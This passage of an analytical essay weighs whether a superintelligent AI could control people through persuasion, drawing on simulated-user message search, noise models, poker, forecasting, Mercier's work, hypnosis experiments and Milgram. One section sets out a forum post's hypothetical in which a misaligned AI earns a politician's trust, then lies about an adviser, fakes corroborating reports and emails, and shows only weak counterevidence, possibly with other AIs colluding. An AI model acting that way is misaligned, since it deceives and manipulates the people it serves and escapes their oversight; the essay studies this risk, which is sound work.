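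A long search also tends to find the simulator's own weaknesses. One reader of *My brush with superhuman persuasion* warns that people can exploit simulated users in ways that don't work on humans. The formula assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-scoring messages as among the rest, but it may well be weaker.

An AI company could test messages on real people instead of in simulation. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the example of the city's driving charge, testing each message on 625 people gives a standard error of 1 pp. The measured effects would then have a correlation of about 0.7 with the true ones. Choosing the best of 100 messages this way would take 62,500 people and gain about 1.8 pp. Testing a million messages would take 625 million conversations, which only a service with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably run. Either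 test would look for the message that works best on average, which may not be the best one for a particular guard.

### Strategies outside the search

Someone who accepts the control claim can reply that the calculation covers only the kinds of message the AI already writes. An approach nobody has tried would have its own average and spread, and an ordinary example of it might do better than the best of a million pleas. Conitzer writes in *Ant Aligned Humans* that a superintelligence would probably have options humans could not have dreamed of. He says nobody can give a direct example, since a human who gave one would have dreamed of it, so he uses an analogy in which ants try to align humans with the interests of ants.

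This is a good reason not to treat the table as an upper limit, but it gives little support for believing in control, because the unknown strategies could add 3 percentage points or 80 and we can't tell from the reply which is more likely. The same reasoning would support the claim that a superintelligence could persuade a stone to move, so we need separate grounds to think that people respond to words in the required way.

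Short experiments don't test whether an AI could earn someone's trust over time and then exploit it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could persuade people by first making itself useful, rather than through salesmanship. In the post's example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs. After many such episodes, the politician starts listening to the AI. The AI then falsely claims that a longtime adviser is working against him. A think-tank report and a flood of emails from voters seem to confirm the claim, but all of them trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest arguments it can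 find.

The politician could fall for this without being gullible, because trusting the AI has worked well and a rival who double-checks everything will be slower. The post expects that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a loyal adviser, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. It assumes a worst case in which the AI is trying hard to deceive, other AIs may collude with it, and nobody has taken precautions. Independent AI systems that check each other's claims would make the deception harder to sustain, although the post doubts that they would always be willing and able to expose each other.

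This route seems more plausible than a sentence that works like an exploit, and it weakens the common reply that a sensible person can just say no. The politician would refuse if a stranger asked him to dismiss his adviser, but here there is no obvious point at which he would refuse. The route fits the control claim less well, because that claim requires success even after a warning. A warning that AIs sometimes lie would help the politician little, since he still would not know which advice was false, but he would probably check if he were told that the AI will try to turn him against this adviser.

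## Reasons to expect that persuasion has a low ceiling

The politician who drops a loyal adviser is an imagined case, and sceptics doubt that real people can be swayed that far. Many would grant that a superintelligence could persuade better than we do, but they expect its advantage to be modest because they think persuasion has a low skill ceiling, meaning that beyond a fairly low level, more skill brings little further success.

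Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling. Two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Medicine and law have higher ceilings, since both take years to learn and most people would never be good at them. In chess, a tiny group of players beats everyone else, and programs beat that group.

### The missing geniuses

Sceptics argue that if political persuasion had as high a ceiling as chess, some people would have risen to power repeatedly in different circumstances. Most famous politicians rose only once or twice, and being the right person at the right moment explains their success about as well as exceptional talent does. Sales looks similar. Sellers need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level their results depend mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

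The shortage of repeat winners is weak evidence, because hardly anyone tries to repeat. A chess master plays thousands of games, but a president doesn't start a new political career from nothing in another country. People who believe in political talent often cite Lyndon Johnson, who mastered the US Senate before he became president. But he gave up on re-election in 1968, when the Vietnam War had turned much of his party against him, so even his talent depended on circumstances. The point about sales may favour AI, because it can make far more attempts than any human seller.

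Defenders of superhuman persuasion also reply that no single human persuader shows how much is possible. A preacher who fails to persuade most people may completely win over a few, and a salesman or a political organiser may win over a different few. If 20 such persuaders each succeed with 10% of people, and their successes are independent, about 88% of people would be persuaded by at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). A machine that could imitate all 20 and pick the right one for each target would also persuade about 88%, without ever outdoing the best human for that target.

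The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If half the population resists all 20 persuaders, the machine can't persuade more than 50% however well it chooses. It would also need to choose the right persuader first, since a target who has just rejected one may not listen to another. *levels of superpersuasion* doubts that people differ enough for fully individual messages to work much better than messages tailored to about 100 standard profiles.

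The same essay points out that much everyday persuasion is a trade. A mediocre car salesman can at least offer a ride in a nice car, an employer can offer status, and a mother's displeasure matters because her son will see her again. An AI that can only talk has little of this to offer or withhold, and its target can close the laptop. It can still offer useful advice, which is how the AI in the politician's case gained influence.

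### What noise does to skill

The activities with the highest ceilings tend to have fixed rules, clear scores and little luck. Persuasion has none of these features, so sceptics infer that its ceiling is low. A small model shows how far this inference holds.

Suppose two persuaders, Ann and Ben, each talk to one resident about the city's driving charge. Ann moves people by d points more than Ben on average. Each result also carries noise, a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s, which stands for everything about the resident and the day that neither persuader controls. The gap between their two results then follows a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation s√2, which is larger than s because both results contribute noise. Ann does better whenever the gap is above zero, so

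P(Ann wins) = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If each of them talks to 100 residents and we compare the averages, the noise shrinks by a factor of √100, or 10.

| Ann's average lead (d) | Noise (s) | Ann wins with one resident each | Ann wins with 100 residents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 4 | 5 | 71% | over 99.9% |
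| 10 | 5 | 92% | over 99.9% |

When there is little noise, Ann wins nearly every time with a lead of one point. With ten times as much noise, she does barely better than a coin flip, and quadrupling her lead only raises her chance to 71%. So the sceptics are right that extra skill raises the chance of winning slowly in a noisy activity. But this also weakens their argument from history, because if noise is high and each politician gets one or two chances, we would see few repeat winners even if some politicians were far more talented than others.

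Nothing in the formula keeps d, the average lead, small. A lead of 10 points brings Ann's chance of winning back to 92%, and a lead of 20 would raise it to 99.8%. Sceptics who infer a ceiling from noise therefore need a separate reason why the average lead can't keep growing. Noise and ceilings are independent, as in noughts and crosses, which has no noise and almost no room for skill. The formula also covers only who wins, not how far people move. Ann could beat Ben every time by moving people nine points to his eight, which would satisfy the comparative claim but wouldn't support the control claim.

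### A noisy game with a superhuman player

Poker combines a lot of luck with opponents who try to resist. *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2017) compares the role of skill in several games using Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. A player's rating rises when they do better than the ratings predicted and falls when they do worse. A player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64% against the weaker player. In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones and everyone ends up with nearly the same rating, so a wide spread of ratings is a sign of skill.

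The researchers measured this by replacing some of the results in a database of chess games with coin flips until the spread of ratings matched that of another game. Chess matched poker when three out of four results were replaced. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) quotes an estimate that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has a 75% chance of being ahead after about a hundred games, which corresponds to winning only about 53 games in every 100. Duersch and colleagues also cite simulations in which a player from the top 1% needed some 1,500 hands to have a 75% chance of being ahead of one from the bottom 1%.

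This did not prevent a program from becoming superhuman. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals over 10,000 hands. It played five at a time from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. According to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand, considered a very high rate. Noam Brown, one of its creators, said it won even when the professionals had time to study its play and adapt.

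Neither noise nor opponents who fight back guarantee a low ceiling, and a narrow spread among human poker players doesn't show that humans are close to the limit. But the poker program Pluribus gained less than five big blinds per hundred hands, and anyone might well have won a single hand against it. A superhuman persuader could likewise be clearly the best over thousands of conversations but unreliable in any one of them. Poker is also easier to practise than persuasion, because the rules never change and a program can play against copies of itself, whereas simulated people are only a rough stand-in for real ones.

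### Forecasting as a test case

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think that forecasting and persuasion both have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no amount of skill can remove, and that humans are already close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than humans at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections.

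A simple example shows how prediction can have a limit. Suppose you flip a fair coin 100 times, then make a second coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads in those flips. Someone who watched all 100 flips could predict the second coin correctly only about 54% of the time, and a superintelligence could do no better. Whether elections are like this is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025.

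Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The institute warns that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

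*AI is Not Normal Technology* also treats the forecasting prediction as already false or about to be, which is premature. If humans are near the limit, we would expect AI to catch up with the best of them and then stall, and so far it has only caught up. A large and lasting lead would refute the prediction. There is some reason to expect one, because human forecasters differ considerably in skill despite the noise. The same newspaper article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

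Even a large lead in forecasting might not carry over to persuasion, because a persuader has to predict what a target will do if they hear one message instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts think AI has improved since but remains behind superforecasters.

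Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they aren't sure how much to allow for "minor" human limitations, such as a persuader's limited patience. In the model above, patience matters a lot. Talking to 100 residents instead of one helps Ann exactly as much as raising her lead from 1 point to 10. Narayanan and Kapoor say speed explains why machines dominate chess but is irrelevant to most real tasks. Typed persuasion may be an exception, since in the experiments Clark describes, expert humans matched AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it.

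### Three meanings of "noisy"

People who say that humans are noisy may mean that humans are hard to predict, hard to influence, or influenced by other things at the same time. These possibilities have different consequences for a persuader who can see how a target responds and try again.

People's unpredictability hinders persuaders less than forecasters, because a persuader can adjust to a person's responses and change how likely that person is to agree. It still makes it harder to learn what works, and this protects a particular individual more than a population. A company can spread its test messages over many users. An AI that wants to persuade one particular guard can start from what worked on other people, but it can't test hundreds of messages on him without changing how he responds.

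Other influences, such as the news, friends and a bad night's sleep, partly cancel out over repeated attempts, but not if they counteract the persuasion. Suppose each weekly conversation raises a woman's support for the driving charge by 5 points, but arguments with her friends undo half of her total gain by the following week. She is up 5 points after the first conversation, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third. If each conversation adds g and a share f of the total fades before the next one, the gain levels off at g/f, which here is 10 points. To get past that limit, the persuader would have to find better arguments, talk to her more often or, as some cults do, separate her from her friends.

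If people are hard to move, meaning that no available message has much effect on them, a persuader gains very little by watching how they respond and trying again. A persuader who tests 1,000 messages, none of which can move the target by more than a point, will at best find one that moves them by a point. That would be a real ceiling. A steady pull from friends is also a ceiling, as long as the persuader can't weaken it, but unpredictability alone is not. The sceptical case therefore depends on evidence that people are hard to move, particularly towards things that would harm them.

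### People as filters

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued for this, most fully in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, he recalls arguing in a 2010 paper with Dan Sperber and others that it would make no evolutionary sense for humans to be gullible. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and more careful listeners would do better. Listeners who believed nothing would miss most of what others could teach them. Mercier therefore expects people to have evolved a filter that lets in useful messages and keeps out most harmful ones.

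Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews experimental evidence that people filter what they are told. They compare a message with what they already believe, adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems, and judge the arguments. He thinks this filter tends to be too cautious, so that people reject good advice about vaccines more often than they accept nonsense. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much, and his evidence includes the small measured effects of election campaigns. When a false belief does spread, he usually attributes this to its intuitive appeal rather than to a brilliant persuader.

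Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are discerning but finds Mercier much less convincing when he concludes that deception is therefore rare and seldom works. This discernment relies on cues, which a persuader can supply. Mercier himself once gave €20 to a stranger who handed him a business card and claimed to be a doctor who had lost his wallet. An AI could choose falsehoods that fit what its target already believes, or earn trust first, as in the politician's case.

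Some cues may also mean less when they come from a machine. A careful 600-word answer to your question takes a person an hour of work, which is a fair sign of good will, but a chatbot can produce the same answer with almost no effort. People could learn to give such cues less weight once they know they are talking to a machine. Experiments can test whether they do, but arguments about our ancestors can't settle it, because our ancestors never met a speaker of this kind.

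Mercier's argument also only partly supports the low-ceiling view. The filter is supposed to let good arguments through, so a superintelligence with much better arguments than ours should be able to change a great many minds, at least where it is right. His theory predicts strong resistance only when a message looks wrong or harmful to the listener, or when its source looks untrustworthy. This is evidence against the control claim but gives little reason to doubt that AI could out-persuade human experts on policy questions or charitable giving.

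### Persuasion as an evolved skill

A related argument concerns how good human speakers already are. Our ancestors' chances of finding mates and allies depended on persuading others, but not on proving theorems. Selection has therefore had a very long time to improve human persuasion and almost none to improve human mathematics. If so, humans should be closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, and AI should surpass us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion.

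Humans evolved to persuade each other, which is a good reason to expect AI to have more trouble surpassing them at persuasion than at an activity they took up recently. But it doesn't show that humans are near the limit. Selection made cheetahs very fast, but cars are faster because they don't run on muscle. Human persuaders also have constraints that a program lacks. They forget what people told them, get tired, and have only one face and one reputation. They also evolved to persuade a few dozen acquaintances in person, which is quite different from typing to strangers.

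This argument is also in tension with Mercier's. If selection improved persuaders and listeners together, the modest success of human persuaders may only mean that the two sides are evenly matched. Rabbits are good at escaping from foxes, but that tells us little about how they will do against cars. A persuader from outside that selection process could upset the balance, or listeners could filter its claims as well as they filter any other speaker's.

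In its strongest version, the evolutionary argument is that the best human persuaders are so close to the limit that nothing can noticeably outdo them. The experiments that Clark describes already count against this version, but they are consistent with a weaker one in which the limit is a few points higher.

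## What hypnosis research says about taking control of a mind

Hypnosis is the oldest proposed example of controlling a person with words alone. If hypnotists could make people do dangerous or criminal things that they would otherwise refuse to do, there would be a precedent for the claim that a superintelligence could take control of a mind, and it would only have to improve on what humans can already do. The claim loses its most natural example if hypnotists have tried hard to do this and failed.

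Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, traces the dispute back to a French commission that in 1784 called animal magnetism, an early form of hypnosis, dangerous to morality. A century later, doctors in Nancy, France, held that a deeply hypnotised person was an automaton who would comply with any suggestion. Doctors at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris replied that even their most deeply hypnotised patients refused suggestions they disliked.

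The argument lasted so long partly because each side could explain away any result that contradicted it. Believers in total control said that anyone who refused hadn't been hypnotized deeply enough, while their opponents said that anyone who complied must have secretly wanted to. Arguments about AI can go the same way if people attribute every failure to a model that isn't yet capable enough and every success to a target who was already willing.

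### Inductions, suggestions and scores

A session usually begins with an induction, in which the hypnotist asks the person to look at an object and talks about relaxation or sleep. The hypnotist then makes suggestions. In the blog post *Hypnosis and Will*, Heap (2025) distinguishes these from instructions. "Lift your right arm" is an instruction, which anyone can follow on purpose. Telling a man that his arm feels so light that it will start to rise is a suggestion, and it has worked if the arm seems to him to rise by itself.

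Researchers use standard tests to measure suggestibility, which is how readily a person responds to suggestions. Form A of the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale has 12 items, so scores run from 0 to 12. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *How is hypnosis measured?* describes a rising-arm item, which a person passes if the arm feels as though it is floating and actually moves up. Other items suggest that an arm is too stiff to bend, or that the person will forget the session afterwards. Most people score in the middle, while smaller groups pass nearly every item or almost none. A hypnotist who reads the same script to a roomful of people will therefore get very different responses.

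These differences in how easily people can be hypnotized last. *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989), a study by Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo, followed 50 people who took the Stanford test as students between 1958 and 1962, then again in 1970 and 1985. The correlation between scores, where 0 means the earlier score is no guide to the later one and 1 means the two line up perfectly, was 0.64 over the first ten years, 0.82 over the next fifteen and 0.71 over the whole period. Half of the people changed by no more than one point.

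However, suggestibility is not completely fixed. *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?* (2008) found that scores fell significantly at a second session, whether people heard the procedure live or on tape, and that participants were less engaged the second time. People's expectations also explained a good part of how they responded. A person's score may therefore reflect interest and expectation as well as a lasting ability.

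### How much an induction adds

A hypnotist adds an induction to ordinary suggestion. *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability*, a review by Kirsch and Braffman, concludes that people respond almost as much to the same suggestions without an induction, and that largely the same people respond strongly either way.

The psychologist John Kihlstrom accepts the overlap but thinks the induction matters more than it suggests. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, he cites a 1961 study by Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg that tried 17 suggestions with and without hypnosis. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, but the induction raised the average by 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that rise would move an average person above about 79% of the scores people get without an induction.

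Both findings can be true, because a correlation doesn't measure how much an induction raises scores. If an induction raised everyone's score by two points, the scores with and without it would still correlate perfectly. So the high correlation doesn't show that hypnosis adds nothing, and researchers still disagree about how much it adds. The added response is to suggestions such as a floating arm. Someone can feel an arm rise and still refuse to give away money, so the claim that hypnosis can control a mind needs evidence about acts that people have reason to refuse.

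### Snakes and acid

The best-known experiments on whether hypnotised people will do dangerous or harmful things began with Loyd Rowland in 1939, and are described in *Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965). Rowland told two deeply hypnotised people that a live rattlesnake in a box was a coil of rope and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it at once and hit a pane of invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two more people reached for the snake although Rowland hadn't disguised what it was. Two people also threw concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant's face when Rowland told them to. He then invited 42 people who weren't hypnotised to pick up the snake, and all but one were too frightened to come near the box.

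P. C. Young repeated Rowland's experiment in 1952. Seven of his eight hypnotised subjects would handle snakes and throw nitric acid, but recoiled when he asked them to do the same things awake. Rowland and Young both concluded that hypnosis had produced behaviour they could not have got in any other way. *Against Their Will*, a 1992 letter in *Fortean Times*, still cites Rowland's experiment as proof that hypnotised people can act against their own moral code.

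But both experimenters pressed the hypnotised people hard to comply and put no similar pressure on those who were awake. Either the hypnosis or the pressure could therefore explain why the two groups behaved differently.

### People who faked hypnosis

Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated Young's procedure in Sydney in 1960 and added the missing comparisons. They used six students who responded very strongly to hypnosis and six who had shown no response in at least two long sessions. Evans told the second six to pretend to be hypnotised and try to fool Orne, the hypnotist. Orne didn't know which students were faking, as he might otherwise have treated them differently without meaning to. *Demand characteristics in psychological research*, from Hypnosis and Suggestion, explains that comparison with fakers is especially useful in hypnosis research because the suggestions reveal the result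 the experimenter hopes for. Anyone given a suggestion to feel less pain, for example, can guess the hoped-for result, so researchers need to see how far people will go on that cue alone.

Each student sat in front of a box with an opening and went through these steps:

1. Orne asked the student to take out a coin, a piece of chalk, a harmless lizard and a harmless tree snake.
2. An assistant in thick gloves put in a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill. Orne asked the student to pick it up. By then the experimenters had silently lowered a sheet of glass across the opening.
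3. Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a dish and let the student watch it eat into a halfpenny for about a minute. He then asked the student to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand straight into soapy water. This acid was real.
4. While Orne washed the student's hand, the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne told the student to feel very angry with Evans and to throw the acid in his face.

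Other students did the tasks awake. Orne showed by his manner that he took one group's compliance for granted. He asked another group whether they would do such obviously dangerous things, and conveyed that he expected them to refuse. He also retested the hypnotised students awake the next day, when they still had no memory of the session.

| Group | Orne's manner | Tried all three dangerous acts | What others in the group did |
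|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply hypnotised | Expected compliance | 5 of 6 | One was too upset by the harmless lizard to continue |
| Faking hypnosis | Expected compliance | 6 of 6 | |
| Awake | Expected compliance | 3 of 6 | Two did both acid tasks but refused the snake |
| Awake | Expected refusal | 1 of 6 | Two more reached for the snake |
| The five hypnotised students, now awake | Did not particularly expect compliance | 0 of 5 | Two tried the snake and threw the acid; one took out the coin |

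Compliance can't be a sign that hypnosis has overcome somebody's will, because the fakers complied too. They weren't hypnotised and had never responded to hypnosis, but they reached for the snake, put their hands in the acid and threw what looked like the same acid at Evans. Comparing only the top and bottom rows is misleading because it seems to support Young, since the same five people did everything under hypnosis and none of them did everything the next day.

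Unlike ordinary volunteers, the fakers had a motive to comply, since refusing would have given them away. For this reason, Orne and Evans included the waking group that Orne expected to comply. Five of its six members did both acid tasks, though they had no pretence to keep up. Another waking group skipped the harmless opening tasks with a coin and a lizard, to test whether these had led people step by step to the dangerous ones. Two of its members tried the snake task and threw the acid, and a third took the coin out of the acid. Orne and Evans admit that they treated people in this group inconsistently, so its results are weak evidence.

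In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had complied reported feeling safe. They assumed responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt, so the snake must have lost its venom or its fangs, or the assistant would duck. One student thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. People may exaggerate their confidence afterwards to excuse what they did, but here they were right about the snake and the throw. University colleagues who saw the tasks outside any experiment refused even to take the coin out of the acid, and pressure didn't change their minds.

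Demand characteristics (cues to what the experimenter wants) explain the results better than hypnosis does. Orne and Evans say that the experimenter could practically decide the outcome in advance by hinting at the response he expected.

Hypnosis may still have had some effect. The hypnotised students said they had felt more passive and less worried about the consequences than when awake, so they and the fakers may have complied for different reasons. The groups were also so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Even six out of six is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true compliance rate as low as 54%. The experiment removes the best evidence that hypnosis can make people commit harmful acts but, as Orne and Evans say, it doesn't settle whether it can.

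### Taking away the assurance of safety

A proper test of control would need participants to believe that the harm was real, but they know that ethical experimenters can't let it be real. Orne found that the word "experiment" by itself changes how people respond. When he asked casual acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically said "Why?", while people who had just agreed to take part in an experiment typically said "Where?"

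In 1939, Milton Erickson tried to weaken this trust. *Hypnosis and Criminal Behavior* (Murray, 1965) describes how he refused to take responsibility for what his subjects did and made clear that he wouldn't mind if they said no. Many of them then refused objectionable requests, including some that they later accepted while awake. This is good evidence that hypnotised people can refuse, but weaker evidence that they would refuse a hypnotist who wanted them to comply, because Erickson removed the pressure to comply along with the reassurance.

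Murray reports that in a 1954 study by Lyon, hypnotized students committed antisocial acts much more readily when the hypnotist persuaded them, so that they could justify what they did, than when he simply commanded them. This suggests that they weren't acting as automatons, since an automaton wouldn't need a justification.

In the 1960s and 1970s, other experimenters chose acts that would be wrong even if nobody got hurt. Heap mentions stealing, dealing in heroin, slandering people and mutilating a Bible. A significant number of hypnotised people complied, but people pretending to be hypnotised were just as likely to. Heap doesn't think these were very good experiments, and a participant could still assume that the heroin deal was staged. Overall, he concludes that no convincing evidence has emerged that hypnotised people obey more than others who face the same demands and pressures.

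The most realistic test took place outside the laboratory. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, describes Milton Kline's work with an attorney who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law. Under hypnosis, the attorney exposed himself in what looked like a public place, which could have ended his career. Kline had arranged with law enforcement to keep the public away, presumably without the attorney's knowledge. Only some of the hypnotists who tried could get him to do it.

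This is the best single piece of evidence for the other side, because an attorney would know better than most people how such an act might harm him. However, he had volunteered for the study and may have suspected that the researchers would protect him. We also can't tell from one case how much the hypnosis contributed. To measure that, Kline would have needed to compare him with similar attorneys who heard the same request from the same people without a hypnotic induction.

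The control claim also requires hypnosis to work on people who have been warned, and a few experiments come close to testing this. In the 1920s, Young let people choose one suggestion from a list and told them to resist it before he hypnotised them. They resisted it, even in a deep trance. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and found the opposite. Orne thinks each hypnotist's expectations probably explain the difference. The suggested acts were harmless, so even Wells's result doesn't show that people can't resist when they have something to lose.

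### The criminal cases

Some people accused of crimes have claimed that a hypnotist made them do it. Orne knew of one documented case in which someone robbed a bank after a hypnotist suggested it. The court convicted the hypnotist as an accomplice and treated the robber as mentally deranged, but declined to rule on whether hypnosis had caused the crime. The two men had a long and intense relationship, and the robber had delusions.

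Orne reviewed the legal cases and found none in which a hypnotist had made a stranger commit a crime. Every case involved a long and close relationship that he thought could explain the events without hypnosis. He compared hypnosis to a couple of drinks, which can give people an excuse for something they half want to do. Belief in the hypnotist's power can provide the same excuse, because people who think they can't resist don't feel responsible.

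One of Kline's cases shows how hard it is to separate these influences. A physician angrily told a patient under hypnosis that she would kill her dog if she went on eating between meals. She went on eating between meals, and she killed the dog. Orne suspects that she might have done so without hypnosis, because her doctor was furious and she may have feared that he would stop treating her. Orne may be right, but nobody can rerun the case without the hypnosis, so his explanation is as hard to test as the one he rejects. Which explanation is correct hardly matters to anyone worried about influence in general, since the doctor's words seem to have had a terrible effect either way.

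### The person, the setting and the hypnotist

How someone responds to standard suggestions depends more on that person than on the hypnotist's skill. The same script works very well on some people and hardly at all on others, and these differences persist for decades. Some people may likewise be unusually open to chatbots, but an exploit would work on nearly everyone. Orne and Evans chose their six hypnotised students because they responded deeply to hypnosis, so even a clear success with all six would not have shown that hypnosis could control almost anyone.

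Skill still matters to some extent. The attorney obeyed some hypnotists and not others, and Orne notes that good hypnotists respond closely to their subjects' subtle cues. An AI could become much better at that. But Orne also argues that this responsiveness gives the subject influence over the hypnotist, who has to keep to suggestions the subject will accept. The French psychologist Pierre Janet described a woman at the Salpêtrière who, under hypnosis, followed suggestions to "stab" people with rubber daggers and "poison" them with powdered sugar in front of judges. After the judges left, students suggested that she was alone and would undress, and she woke up at once.

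Hypnosis seems to have more influence on people who are already ambivalent. Orne notes that patients have given up symptoms under hypnosis after ordinary persuasion had failed, and he counts this as a real increase in control. But these patients had gone to a doctor because they wanted to get better, and faith healers sometimes achieve the same result. A persuader who can't overcome anyone's will could still have a large effect on people who are close to a decision.

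These findings don't set a limit on every possible persuader. Human hypnotists have tried a narrow range of methods, mostly in short sessions with volunteers, and a superintelligence might find others. Their record is evidence against one route to control, in which a special state of mind makes people unable to refuse. It is much weaker evidence about what a persuader could do by earning somebody's trust over months, as in the politician's case. The bank robbery followed a long relationship, so it fits this gradual building of trust better than it fits a trance that makes strangers obey.

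The students who complied without hypnosis are also evidence about influence, and it isn't very reassuring. In Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the other person was an actor who screamed and begged the volunteers to stop. Forty psychiatrists guessed that about one volunteer in 1,000 would give the strongest shock. According to Orne, between 30% and 66% did, depending on the version of the experiment. So when critics of the control claim say that ordinary people would obviously refuse, we should give little weight to their intuition, and probably to that of experts too.

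Milgram's volunteers, like the students in Sydney, obeyed a scientist who stood in the room and appeared to be responsible for everyone's safety. An AI that only sends text would have to gain that kind of trust, for example by posing as an employer or a doctor. It could then get people to do harmful things without any unusual power over minds. This trust would be much harder to gain in the password test described earlier, because the targets know who is writing to them and what it wants. An AI that meant to deceive people wouldn't give them this warning, just as fraudsters don't.

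## Whether intelligence makes people more influential

Someone who still expects a superintelligence to control people can argue that every hypnotist so far has been human, and that a more intelligent persuader might find better methods. This argument assumes that more intelligence brings more influence. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but psychologists have spent decades studying whether more intelligent people are better at leading, selling and negotiating.

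Most of this research defines intelligence as general cognitive ability, which is what different intelligence tests measure in common. People who do well on vocabulary questions tend to do well on number series and spatial puzzles too, and an IQ score reflects this overlap. The usual IQ scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean.

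### Leaders and salespeople

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 separate samples in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for measurement error. The correlation rose to 0.27 after also correcting for the narrower range of intelligence among the people studied.

Among salespeople, the link between intelligence and success depends on how success is measured. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues, 1998) found that general cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with the ratings salespeople received, but only 0.04 with how much they sold.

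These correlations are easier to understand as the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more successful. If intelligence and success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. It is 50% when r is 0 and 100% when r is 1.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent of two people does better |
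|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.21 | 57% |
| Leadership, corrected for narrow range | 0.27 | 59% |
| Ratings of salespeople | 0.40 | 63% |
| Actual sales | 0.04 | 51% |

Intelligence therefore gives a leader a modest advantage, and it barely helps to predict who will sell more. The website Business Psychology suggests that highly intelligent salespeople may impress their supervisors in other ways, for example by mentoring younger colleagues even though this reduces their own sales somewhat. They may also simply be good at persuading their supervisors, in which case the 0.40 would be evidence of influence over the boss rather than over customers.

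What someone sells also depends on the product and the territory. If employers give the hardest accounts to their brightest people, the 0.04 correlation between intelligence and actual sales understates how much intelligence helps. But the same sales figures correlated more strongly with personality, at 0.26 for potency, a part of extraversion, and 0.41 for achievement, a part of conscientiousness. If hard work matters more than intelligence in sales, an AI's ability to keep going without getting tired or discouraged may help it more than its intelligence does.

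Personality also predicts leadership about as well as intelligence does. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) cite correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 for personality traits, compared with the 0.21 for intelligence. They criticize earlier reviews for never comparing such traits at the same time, which left it unclear how much each one contributed by itself.

### Negotiators

In a meta-analysis by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted how negotiations turned out. Effects were stronger in real negotiations than in the laboratory, so laboratory studies may understate them. Psychologists had long believed that personal characteristics make little difference to how well people negotiate, a belief that Sharma and colleagues trace to an early review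 of limited data. Even so, Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, describes the results for personal differences in general as relatively weak.

Intelligence may help with only part of negotiation. Negotiators can make a deal more valuable for both sides, or they can take a larger share for themselves. An earlier review, also called *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, concludes that intelligence and creativity consistently help people reach win-win agreements. But somebody worried about manipulation would want to know whether intelligent people are better at getting others to accept a bad deal.

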